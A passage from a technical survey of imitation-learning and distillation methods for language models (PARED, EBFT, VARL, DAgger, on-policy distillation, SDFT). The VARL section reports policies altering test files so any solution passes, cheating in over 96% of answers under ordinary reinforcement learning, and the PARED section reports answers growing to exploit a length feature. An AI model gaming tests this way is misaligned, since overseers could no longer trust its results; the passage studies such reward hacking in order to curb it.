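With refitting, answers grew only from 553 tokens to 648, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the policy won 84% of direct comparisons with the one trained on the frozen reward. When training started from the original model instead of the SFT model, the frozen reward caused no such growth, and the direct comparison was inconclusive. One likely reason is that SFT had already removed most of the differences that the eight features could detect. At the start of the refitted runs, the discriminator's AUC was 0.52 when starting from the SFT model and 0.83 when starting from the original model.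 A discriminator with so few real differences to learn from can easily put large weights on accidental ones, and those weights stay fixed if it is frozen.

Leaving length out of the features was another remedy:

| Features and starting point | Frozen discriminator (% wins) | Refitted discriminator (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| With length, original model | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| With length, SFT model | 58.1 | 85.8 |
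| Without length, original model | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Without length, SFT model | 83.7 | 84.6 |

With the length feature removed, a frozen discriminator did about as well as a refitted one, and the SFT stage made no difference. The judge evaluated the top and bottom halves of the table in separate batches, so comparisons between them are rough, but batching is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points from the original model. A developer who can identify an exploitable feature may be better off deleting it than adding adversarial training, although answers could still get longer if Gemma-3-27B rates longer ones as more helpful.

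The study's best result, a policy that won 85.8% of comparisons, is also open to some doubt. During refitted training after SFT, the overall distance between the policy's features and the expert's roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, and the distance in length grew fivefold. The policy therefore moved away from the demonstrations while its win rate rose. Its answers were also longer than the expert's, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences in length or style may explain part of the gain. A second judge that corrects for length, or a few human raters, would help show how large that part is.

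### EBFT: matching features without a discriminator

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do without a discriminator. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), turns each answer y into a long list of numbers φ(y) and minimises the squared distance between the policy's average and the expert's:

L = ‖ E_π[ φ(y) ] − E_expert[ φ(y) ] ‖²

The gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient. If the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward for answer ŷ is

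r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ) · [ φ(y) − average φ of the policy's other answers ]

where y is the demonstration. The first part of the product rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other answers.

Suppose the expert answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, the policy answers A 90% of the time, and φ only records which answer was given. The average reward is 2 · (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6 for A and 2 · (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6 for B, so the policy moves toward B. Both rewards are zero when the policy matches the expert's 60/40 split. Without the subtracted policy term, A would always have the higher reward (1.2 against 0.8), and the policy would end up answering A every time, as with dynamic fine-tuning.

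The same formula makes a runaway like PARED's less likely. If length were the only feature, the formula would reward longer answers while the policy's answers were shorter than the expert's on average, and penalize them once the policy's were longer. EBFT freezes the program that computes the features, but the direction of the reward changes whenever the policy does, so the formula is in effect a linear discriminator refitted at every step.

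The features are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. EBFT rescales them so that a few strongly correlated features do not dominate. To save time, the policy generates continuations of only 8 tokens, starting from many points in each demonstration, so most of the text it conditions on is the expert's.

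Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The table gives each method's best results on programming tests and its SFT loss on held-out demonstrations.

| Method | Solved with one answer (%) | Solved by at least one of 16 answers (%) | SFT loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 72.8 | 0.289 |
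| EBFT | 54.8 | 77.1 | 0.207 |
| RL with a verifier | 53.5 | 75.2 | 0.774 |

EBFT matched training with a verifier without checking whether programs worked. When trained on raw GitHub code, which has no tests, it solved 54.8% of problems with one answer, compared with 50.4% for SFT. The gain over SFT was smaller in translation. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, EBFT scored 0.725, SFT 0.717 and reinforcement learning 0.697. Reinforcement learning used BLEU as its reward, and its translations sometimes continued into a list of versions in other languages.

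Surprisingly, EBFT reached a lower SFT loss than SFT did, even in runs that did not include that loss in training (about 0.25). Jelassi and colleagues explain that their rescaled objective approximates the same divergence when the policy is close to the expert. That explains why EBFT lowers the loss, but not why SFT failed to lower it as far. The model could represent a better policy than the one SFT found, so longer training or other settings might have improved the baseline.

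The choice of features had only a modest effect. Activations from a network with random weights were somewhat worse than those from the 1.5B copy, and those from a 7B model were no better. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that EBFT succeeds by matching the meaning of answers. Removing the rescaling did much more harm. The method has worked on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but only with short continuations, and each update is slower than in SFT.

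### VARL: multiplying the discriminator's score by a verifier's verdict

Policies exploit programmed rewards as well as learned ones. Damani and colleagues use demonstrations to limit this in VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which gives the policy the reward

R = V · D

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's score.

Countdown-Code, which RAL also used, gives the policy an easy way to cheat. The model returns a test file along with its solution, and it can alter the file so that any solution passes. Suppose the discriminator has learned to recognise altered files:

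| Answer | V | D | V · D | V + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, test file unchanged | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Wrong solution, test file unchanged | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Test file altered | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

With the sum, altering the file earns much more reward than trying honestly and failing. The product cuts that reward to almost nothing, but this is still slightly more than an honest failure earns, so the policy has some incentive to cheat on puzzles it can't solve. In the experiments, the sum led to cheating on Countdown-Code but worked about as well as the product for fixing bugs, where the verifier and the discriminator seldom conflict.

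The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT on demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini. VARL raised the share of puzzles the policy really solved from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with a verifier that could not be fooled. The policy cheated in about 1% of its answers. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same SFT model, it cheated more than 96% of the time. A KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model did not prevent this at either strength Damani and colleagues tried, probably because a cheating answer shares most of its tokens with an honest one.

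Cheating under VARL rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy. That explains why cheating fell, but not why it fell so far. They had deliberately included cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, and a discriminator that compares distributions should not penalise a policy that cheats 10% of the time. Perhaps the policy came to sample cheating so rarely that it could not rediscover it. This would be the mode collapse described earlier, though here it would be beneficial. The low rate would then depend partly on luck and might not hold in another run.

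The other two experiments tested whether demonstrations preserve style. For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its edits were close to human ones in size. Training with the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Judging whether an edit is correct requires understanding the program, which is harder than recognising that the edit is small.

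For stories, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one, so this part of the reward was subjective. With Llama-3.1-8B, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model, GPT-5.5. Stories from ordinary reinforcement learning won slightly more often, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in tone and style. Its slightly lower win rate seems acceptable if readers will see more than one story.

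### What a small feature set leaves out

PARED has only 44 weights, few enough to learn from 500 demonstrations. VARL used 15,000 to 25,000 demonstrations in each experiment, and EBFT used 40,000 or more. Nobody appears to have tested either with a few hundred.

A policy cannot learn from a reward what the reward's features do not measure. PARED's results for the two audiences seem to illustrate this. Starting from the original model with 4,000 demonstrations, PARED did slightly better than SFT for adults (75.3% against 71.9%) but much worse for children (68.7% against 85.8%). None of the eight features measures whether a child would understand the words. SFT trains the model to copy the demonstrations' wording directly, so the model learns this without a feature for it. PARED after SFT reached 91.5% for children, which is consistent with SFT supplying what the features miss and the KL penalty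 preserving most of it.

The weights are also harder to interpret than they first appear. The five topics have no names, so a person has to guess what each one is about from typical answers. The helpfulness score comes from a 27B language model, and nobody can inspect how the model arrives at it. The pairwise products also make the effect of one feature depend on another. In the frozen discriminator for children, length had a weight of 3.75 on its own and −4.52 when multiplied by helpfulness, so the effect of a longer answer depends on how helpful it is. Even so, Wiliński and colleagues found the length problem by looking at the weights, which would be impossible with EBFT's activations or a discriminator that reads the full text.

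VARL takes a middle course for stories by giving its discriminator only a summary written by another language model. The summary can hold far more information than eight numbers, and developers can change what it covers by editing a prompt. But it still omits most of the story's sentences, so a policy could write clumsy prose with a well-structured plot and lose little reward.

A small feature set therefore works best when the developer can specify which properties matter but has too few demonstrations to learn them another way. It would be sensible to measure a few properties outside the set, such as reading level or factual errors, before and after training, because neither the reward nor the discriminator's AUC would show if they got worse.

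## On-policy distillation: learning from a teacher's view of the student's own answers

RARO, SPIN and PARED all learn from answers that an expert wrote before training began. If the expert is still available during training, the policy can act first and then find out what the expert would have done in the same situation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which uses this idea to remedy compounding errors. On-policy distillation applies the idea to language models, with another model as the expert. In one recent version, the student can act as its own teacher when its prompt includes a demonstration.

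### DAgger

DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded actions, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The policy performs the task itself and reaches states that the expert might never have reached.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled states to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
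5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take over for a random share of the steps so a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

DAgger's extra loss is at most μHε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself. The bound for cloning is H²ε, with ε measured in the expert's states. The constant μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert then takes over, so it is small when mistakes are easy to recover from.

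If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, μ is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that a single token can cause. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and ε is 0.001. If the expert can repair nearly any mistake, so that no token lowers its chance of success by more than 2 percentage points, the policy's success rate is at most 2 points below the expert's. If one wrong digit makes a correct answer impossible, μ is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out a policy that always fails. A teacher that checks its work and backtracks should therefore be more useful than one that can only continue a correct solution.

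The guarantee also needs a small ε. DAgger can only get close to the lowest error that any single available policy achieves over all the collected states, and that error may be large if the student is too limited to copy the expert.

DAgger is impractical for text when the expert is human, because someone would have to supply the next token for thousands of unfinished answers. A language model can supply the next token at every position in an answer in one pass.

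### How the teacher scores an answer

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, were among the first to train language models this way. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by an AI company, describes a simple version:

1. **Sample.** The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
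2. **Score.** The teacher processes each answer and returns the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
3. **Compare.** The program calculates a reward for every token, rₜ = log [ π_T(yₜ | sₜ) / π(yₜ | sₜ) ], where π_T is the teacher and π the student.
4. **Update.** A reinforcement learning step uses these rewards to adjust the student, and the student then writes new answers.

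Suppose the student has written "The color of the sky is" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| grey | 0.15 | 0.01 | −2.71 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.92 |

The average reward, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.30, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Maximising the reward therefore minimises reverse KL in the states the student reaches. Adversarial imitation with a log-odds reward has the same aim, but its discriminator has to estimate the ratio between the expert's and student's probabilities, while on-policy distillation can calculate the ratio exactly.

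If the student happens to write "blue", this version makes no use of the much larger disagreement about "grey". LMSYS (2026), an organisation that develops software for language models, describes an alternative that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for several likely tokens at each position. This gives a less noisy signal but requires more data from the teacher.

Each reward affects only its own token, although an early token can also lead to disagreements later. The update is therefore not quite the gradient of reverse KL for whole answers. Thinking Machines Lab tried including later rewards in each token's update and saw no improvement.

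One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4B model, treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

### Dense scores and their price

A discriminator like RAL's gives one score for a whole answer, so a low score on a 2,000-token solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. On-policy distillation scores each of the 2,000 tokens.

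To measure the difference, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and a verifier, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Distillation reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. But the teacher had already learned to solve the problems through reinforcement learning, so this reduction is available only to someone who already has a good teacher.

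Scoring every token isn't enough by itself. R-AIRL usually did worse when its discriminator did this, but that discriminator had to learn its scores from limited data and kept changing during training. A distillation teacher can stay fixed, so training doesn't have to keep two models in balance. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's answers. This protects against exploits like the ever-longer answers in PARED, but the student still copies the teacher's mistakes.

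The Qwen3 technical report contains the best-known compute comparison, which Thinking Machines Lab cites. After SFT on a teacher's answers, the model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. From that starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to go from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating a trend, it estimated that further SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times the compute to reach the same score. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten percentage points amounts to three problems.

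The method also lets a model learn a lot from each prompt. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on 5,120 sampled answers to a single mathematics problem, and the model came close to the teacher's AIME score. By contrast, training repeatedly on one problem with rewards from a verifier often just teaches the model to memorize the final answer.

Both AIME results came after a large round of SFT. This is probably essential for a weak student, because reverse KL only changes the probabilities of tokens that the student sometimes writes, whereas SFT can introduce new ones. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL can also make answers less varied, and they saw unstable training signals where the teacher was uncertain. They address this by adding forward KL to the loss.

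The main drawback of on-policy distillation is that it needs the teacher's probabilities throughout training. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but a commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide them, which is why GAD trains a discriminator instead. A human expert can't provide them either.

### SDFT: a teacher made from a demonstration

A teacher can be the same size as its student. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of FLAN-T5-Large on school mathematics. The copy scored 20.5%, against 14.4% for the original model. They then used the copy to teach the original, which ended up scoring higher than its teacher.

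Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, went further and used one model in both roles. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the student's prompt contains only the question. The teacher's prompt also contains the demonstration, presented as an example response, and an instruction to write a new answer with its reasoning. Only the student writes, producing a single answer. Both roles then compute probabilities for that answer's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

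If x is the question and c the demonstration, the implied reward for an answer y is

r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

This is how much the demonstration raises the answer's log probability. SDFT is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning without a trained reward model. It assumes that a model with the demonstration in its prompt behaves like the policy the developer wants.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this assumption on a task that requires choosing the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with the demonstrations in its prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising because the prompt contained the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The model prompted with demonstrations, which serves as the teacher, was also closer to the original model than an SFT-trained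 model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. Training was still on-policy, because it compared the teacher's and student's distributions at positions in the student's own answers. The teacher's weights were a slowly moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results, and a teacher that changed with every update made training unstable.

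### New skills and forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage its earlier abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, and measured forgetting on six general tests, including HumanEval and IFEval. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on the six tests.

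| Method | Chemistry (%) | Tool use (%) | Medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task and forgot almost nothing. Over half of SFT's forgetting after chemistry training came from IFEval, where its score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, while SDFT's fell to 66.8%. The researchers chose each method's settings for accuracy on the new task, which may have made SFT forget more than it had to. But SDFT also had the better trade-off when they plotted new-task accuracy against retention of earlier abilities. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, SDFT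 kept the earlier skills, while SFT lost much of each skill once the next task began.

An unequal comparison weakens the evidence that SDFT teaches new facts better than SFT. In a test based on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT, and scored 98% on indirect questions, compared with 80%. However, SDFT's teacher had both the article and the answer in its prompt, while SFT trained only on questions and answers. SDFT scored 75% when the teacher had only the article, and did worse than that, and therefore worse than SFT, when the teacher had only the answer, which is the same information SFT used.

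SDFT is more promising for reasoning models when the demonstrations contain no reasoning. On the medical questions, Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% before training, 23.5% after SFT and 43.7% after SDFT. SFT also shortened its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, while SDFT shortened it only to 4,180. The teacher is the same reasoning model, so it assigns higher probability to answers with long reasoning.

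SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. Unlike GRPO, it needs only one sampled answer per prompt.

### Why SFT overwrites more

When the student writes the answer, the teacher's probabilities for most tokens are close to the student's, so those tokens change the student little. SFT instead trains the student to reproduce every token of the expert's text, including harmless differences in wording. Uemura and Suzuki (2026) build a theory on this contrast in *Learning without Overwriting*.

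They treat reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are intermediate statements. Steps that only reword a statement are easy, while those that advance the argument are difficult. SFT trains the model on every step of a demonstrated path. In their model of self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists only the difficult steps, so the update changes probabilities only at the nodes where those steps begin.

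They prove that self-distillation on later tasks never lowers the probability of a difficult step that the model learned for an earlier one. Under SFT, old paths that conflict with the new task gradually lose probability. If a model has ten equally likely ways to solve an old problem and four of them conflict with the new task, long training leaves it with at most 60% of its former success rate. However, because self-distillation is selective, it leaves in place bad habits in the easy steps that SFT can correct.

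The no-forgetting result depends heavily on the assumption that related tasks never require different difficult steps from the same point. Uemura and Suzuki call this assumption strong. Under it, conflicts arise only in the easy steps, which self-distillation leaves unchanged. They also tested Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability. SFT made the model worse at algebra, but self-distillation did not. However, the hints applied only where an answer had gone wrong, and the program capped their effect on the teacher, so the setup kept the changes local.

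A model can forget even when it is trained on its own samples. When Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using answers from that same model, the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. A finite batch never matches the model's distribution exactly, so each update shifts the model slightly, and the stored answers then no longer come from its current distribution. A fixed teacher would counteract this drift.

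Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compare on-policy distillation with SFT more directly in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their teacher was the student with feedback in its prompt, such as an error message or one of its own successful solutions. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with each method, using the teacher's correct answers for SFT.

| Method | Programming (%) | Average on other tests (%) |
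|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 |

On-policy training forgot only one point less than SFT, and SFT was slightly better on IFEval. On-policy training had a clearer advantage on the new task. In this experiment, SFT lost only 2 points on the other tests, compared with 12 when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a different model on chemistry answers from GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics, where SFT caused little forgetting when the expert was an RL-trained version of the student and considerably more when it was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

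Much of what people call forgetting under SFT therefore seems to come from training on text unlike the model's own. A developer who can't afford on-policy training could have the model rewrite each demonstration in its own words before fine-tuning on it. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a similar method on tool use, training the student on answers the teacher had written in advance. This method did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT.

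On-policy distillation can also restore skills that a model lost in earlier training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model on general chat prompts then raised the score to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

### Weak models and leaked habits

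SDFT works only if the model can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B Qwen2.5 model, but 4 points better with a 7B model and 7 points better with a 14B model. Hübotter and colleagues saw the same trend using feedback instead of demonstrations. Their method did worse than GRPO with a 1.5B model and clearly better with larger ones.

The teacher also can't easily demonstrate a style of answer that the model doesn't already use. Shenfeld and colleagues struggled to turn a model that did not reason in writing into one that did. For such a large change, SFT on expert traces is probably still the better first step.

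The student also sometimes begins its answer with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when its prompt contains no such text. It learns these openings from the teacher, whose prompt does include an example text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed the openings without reducing accuracy. The researchers call this a heuristic fix, and it would not address references to the example later in the answer.

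### Scoring only part of each answer

The teacher can score each token as soon as the student writes it, so training can use unfinished answers. A discriminator that judges only the final answer, like RARO's, can't give a score until the student has finished.

In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026), Yao, Dou and Liu examined how much of an answer the teacher needs to score. The student and teacher had 1.5B parameters each, and answers were up to 7,168 tokens long. In an experiment with one problem and a fixed set of answers, scoring more than the first 1,024 tokens added little. Later tokens were still informative, but their information overlapped with that of earlier tokens. Training on the first 1,024 tokens alone closed 46.5% of the gap between student and teacher on tokens 3,073 to 4,096.

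Their method picks a random length limit for each batch. In the best setting for mathematics, half the batches stop at 1,024 tokens and one in seven continues to the full length. Accuracy was 63.21%, compared with 62.50% for full answers, with about 45% of the computation per update. This gain is only about two answers out of 280, so the useful result is the saving in computation. When more batches stopped early, accuracy fell to between 58% and 59%. Programming needed longer answers, and its best setting reduced the time by about 40%.

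### Use in production

Post-training for the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 includes on-policy distillation. By July 2026, the training framework Miles also supported it. According to LMSYS, Miles can train the student on the teacher's scores alone or add a reward for completing the task. The added reward pushes the student toward correct answers even where the teacher would have made a mistake.

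## When the expert cannot be copied: limited students, poor coverage and noisy demonstrations

In theory, SFT can be optimal, with an error that does not grow with answer length, but only if the student can represent the expert and the demonstrations contain no noise. In practice, one or both conditions often fail. In June 2026, two groups each dropped one of the conditions to explain why on-policy distillation often does better than SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to students that are too limited to copy the expert, while Sriraman and colleagues attribute it to experts that make random mistakes.

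### Experts that the student can and cannot copy

Zhang and colleagues found that when the expert is an RL-trained copy of the student, SFT matches it and distillation does no better. They tested this on Countdown, GSM8K and DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 harder mathematics problems.

They also tried SFT with a foreign expert on two of the tasks. The expert for GSM8K was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves more than 95% of the problems, and the expert for Countdown was the dataset's own solutions. Both students did much worse than their experts. The Countdown student also did much worse on puzzles with larger numbers than it had trained on, whereas the student of the RL-trained expert kept up with its expert on those puzzles too. The forgetting mentioned earlier for GSM8K lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 2 points with the foreign expert and by at most half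 a point with the RL-trained one.

The Countdown comparison is an extreme one, though. A ready-made solution presumably leaves out the trial and error that a 3B model needs to find it, so the comparison partly reflects the old problem of bare answers. Zhang and colleagues also did not distil on-policy from the foreign experts in these tests, so the results show that SFT falls short with such an expert, but not that distillation would have closed the gap. Finally, an RL-trained copy of the student is an expert that the student can represent, but it also writes very much like the student, and the experiment does not show which of these matters.

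### Useful answers that the expert rarely gives

Zhang and colleagues then prove that most demonstrations can be useless to a limited student, even when an answer is a single step, so errors cannot compound.

The proof uses prompts with three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives an elegant answer that the student cannot write. The student can write only the other two, one right and one wrong. The expert gives the right one with probability 1/C and never gives the wrong one. C is again the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the best student's probability for an answer and the expert's. Both the expert and the best student earn the full reward of 1.

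A learner can only guess between the two until the student's right answer appears in the demonstrations. If the expert gives that answer once in 1,000 times, the numbers for one prompt are as follows.

| Demonstrations of the prompt | Chance that the right answer has appeared | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.98 |

With C = 1, a single demonstration would be enough. In general, for any method that learns from N stored demonstrations, there are problems on which the reward falls short by an amount of order

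min{ 1, C · log |Π| / N }

where |Π| is again the number of policies the student can represent. To keep the shortfall constant while C goes from 1 to 1,000, a developer needs 1,000 times the demonstrations.

An on-policy learner needs one query, in which the student writes one of its two answers and the teacher returns that answer's probability, either 0.001 or 0. The elegant answer no longer matters because the student never writes it. Success now depends on how often the *starting model* writes useful answers, and Zhang and colleagues' on-policy guarantee depends on that model's coverage instead of the expert's. They prove it for a simplified algorithm that samples only from the starting model, so it doesn't strictly cover the distillation people use in practice. The guarantee also improves more slowly with extra data, as 1/√N instead of 1/N.

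### Answer length matters again

When the student cannot represent the expert exactly, the error guarantee for SFT again depends on sequence length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that SFT can pick a bad student even when a nearly perfect one is available and data are unlimited.

Suppose answers have 500 tokens and there are two candidate students. The first copies the expert exactly, except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives each of the expert's tokens half the probability that the expert does. Its average excess loss is 0.001 · 500 · log 2, or about 0.35. The second is slightly wrong on every prompt, with an excess loss of 0.30 per answer. SFT selects the second student, although the first is flawless on 99.9% of prompts. With 5,000 tokens, the first student's excess loss would be about 3.5, because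 the log loss keeps growing with each token even after the answer has already failed, and SFT would select a far worse rival over it.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap between whole answers by the squared Hellinger distance, as in the SFT guarantee. If the best available student is at a distance of 0.001, SFT can produce a student whose distance grows in proportion to answer length, reaching around 0.5 for 500 tokens if we ignore constants.

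A technique from statistics, the ρ-estimator, avoids this with stored demonstrations alone:

min over π, max over π′:  Σ τ( π(y | x) / π′(y | x) ),  where τ(z) = (√(1/z) − 1) / (√(1/z) + 1)

The sum runs over demonstrations, and each candidate π is compared with its strongest rival π′. The function τ lies between −1 and 1. If π gives an answer a millionth of the rival's probability, the penalty is 0.998, whereas the log loss would add 13.8 and keep rising as the probability fell further. One prompt that π handles very badly therefore cannot outweigh 999 that it handles perfectly. The formula is a two-player game, like adversarial imitation, but it requires no sampled answers. It also requires far too much computation to use with a language model.

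Methods that need less computation have limits. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token, including some that query the expert interactively, has a worst-case error that grows in proportion to length. The proof relies on a narrow case in which the student has a separate policy for every position, unlike a transformer, and the best student's distance from the expert is only 2^(−H), where H is the number of tokens. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption and for a simple class of models, that no efficient algorithm can nearly eliminate the growth by learning from samples. This second result does not rule out reducing the growth to about √H, and it does not apply to a learner that can read the expert's probabilities. Whether querying the expert in some cleverer way would help is an open question.

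Zhang and colleagues think distance from the expert is the wrong target. The ρ-estimator already gets as close as possible without any queries, so they argue that the advantage of on-policy training must come from finding students that earn higher rewards, not students that are closer to the expert. In their three-answer problem, for example, the student that is always right is at a distance of 1.94 from the expert on a scale from 0 to 2, and the student that is always wrong is at 2. A method guaranteed only to get about as close as possible therefore hardly favors the right student over the wrong one.

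### When a teacher's scores help a limited student

A good expert may still be a poor judge of what a limited student should do. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with answers that are points on a plane. A policy scatters its answers around a centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its height y is at least 0, whatever its horizontal position x. The expert's centre is (−2, 2), so 97.7% of its answers earn the reward.

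For policies of this kind, the reverse KL is half the squared distance between the two centres. One student can place its centre anywhere on the vertical line x = 0. The closest point to the expert is (0, 2), which has the expert's height, so this student's expected reward is 0.977. Another student can place its centre only on the diagonal y = x. The squared distance from (m, m) to the expert is

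(m + 2)² + (m − 2)² = 2m² + 8

which is smallest at m = 0. Half of this student's answers then fall below zero, and its expected reward is 0.5. It could have earned 0.999 at (3, 3), but that is much farther from the expert.

Forward KL has the same values here, because all the policies have the same spread. SFT with unlimited data would therefore produce the same two students. So the example shows when imitation of either kind works for a limited student, but it gives no reason to prefer on-policy training to SFT.

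The general condition starts by splitting the teacher's score for an answer, usually its log probability, into three parts:

score(x, y) = α · r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

Here r is the true reward, α is how strongly the score follows it, h is everything else the teacher prefers, and b depends only on the prompt. Any score can be split this way without further assumptions. The bound below requires that no student policy whose average score is within ε of the best gains more than δ from h relative to the best student. The reward of such a policy is then at most (ε + δ)/α below the best student's.

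A student's limits can protect it from irrelevant biases in the teacher's scores. Suppose the teacher assigns a log probability of −10 to a long correct answer, −14 to a long wrong one and −6 to a short wrong one. If the student can write all three, maximising the log probability leads it to the short wrong answer. If the student always writes long answers, the teacher's bias toward short ones does no harm, and maximising the log probability leads it to the correct answer.

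Zhang and colleagues tested the condition by distilling each of two 7B teachers into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with identical settings and three runs per teacher. The student's average on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They estimated the bound (ε + δ)/α for each teacher from 162 saved copies of the student, and it was smaller for Skywork at every ε. This shows that the bound is consistent with the results, but not that it can predict them, because the saved copies came from the same training runs. The student may also have improved more with Skywork simply because Skywork is better at mathematics.

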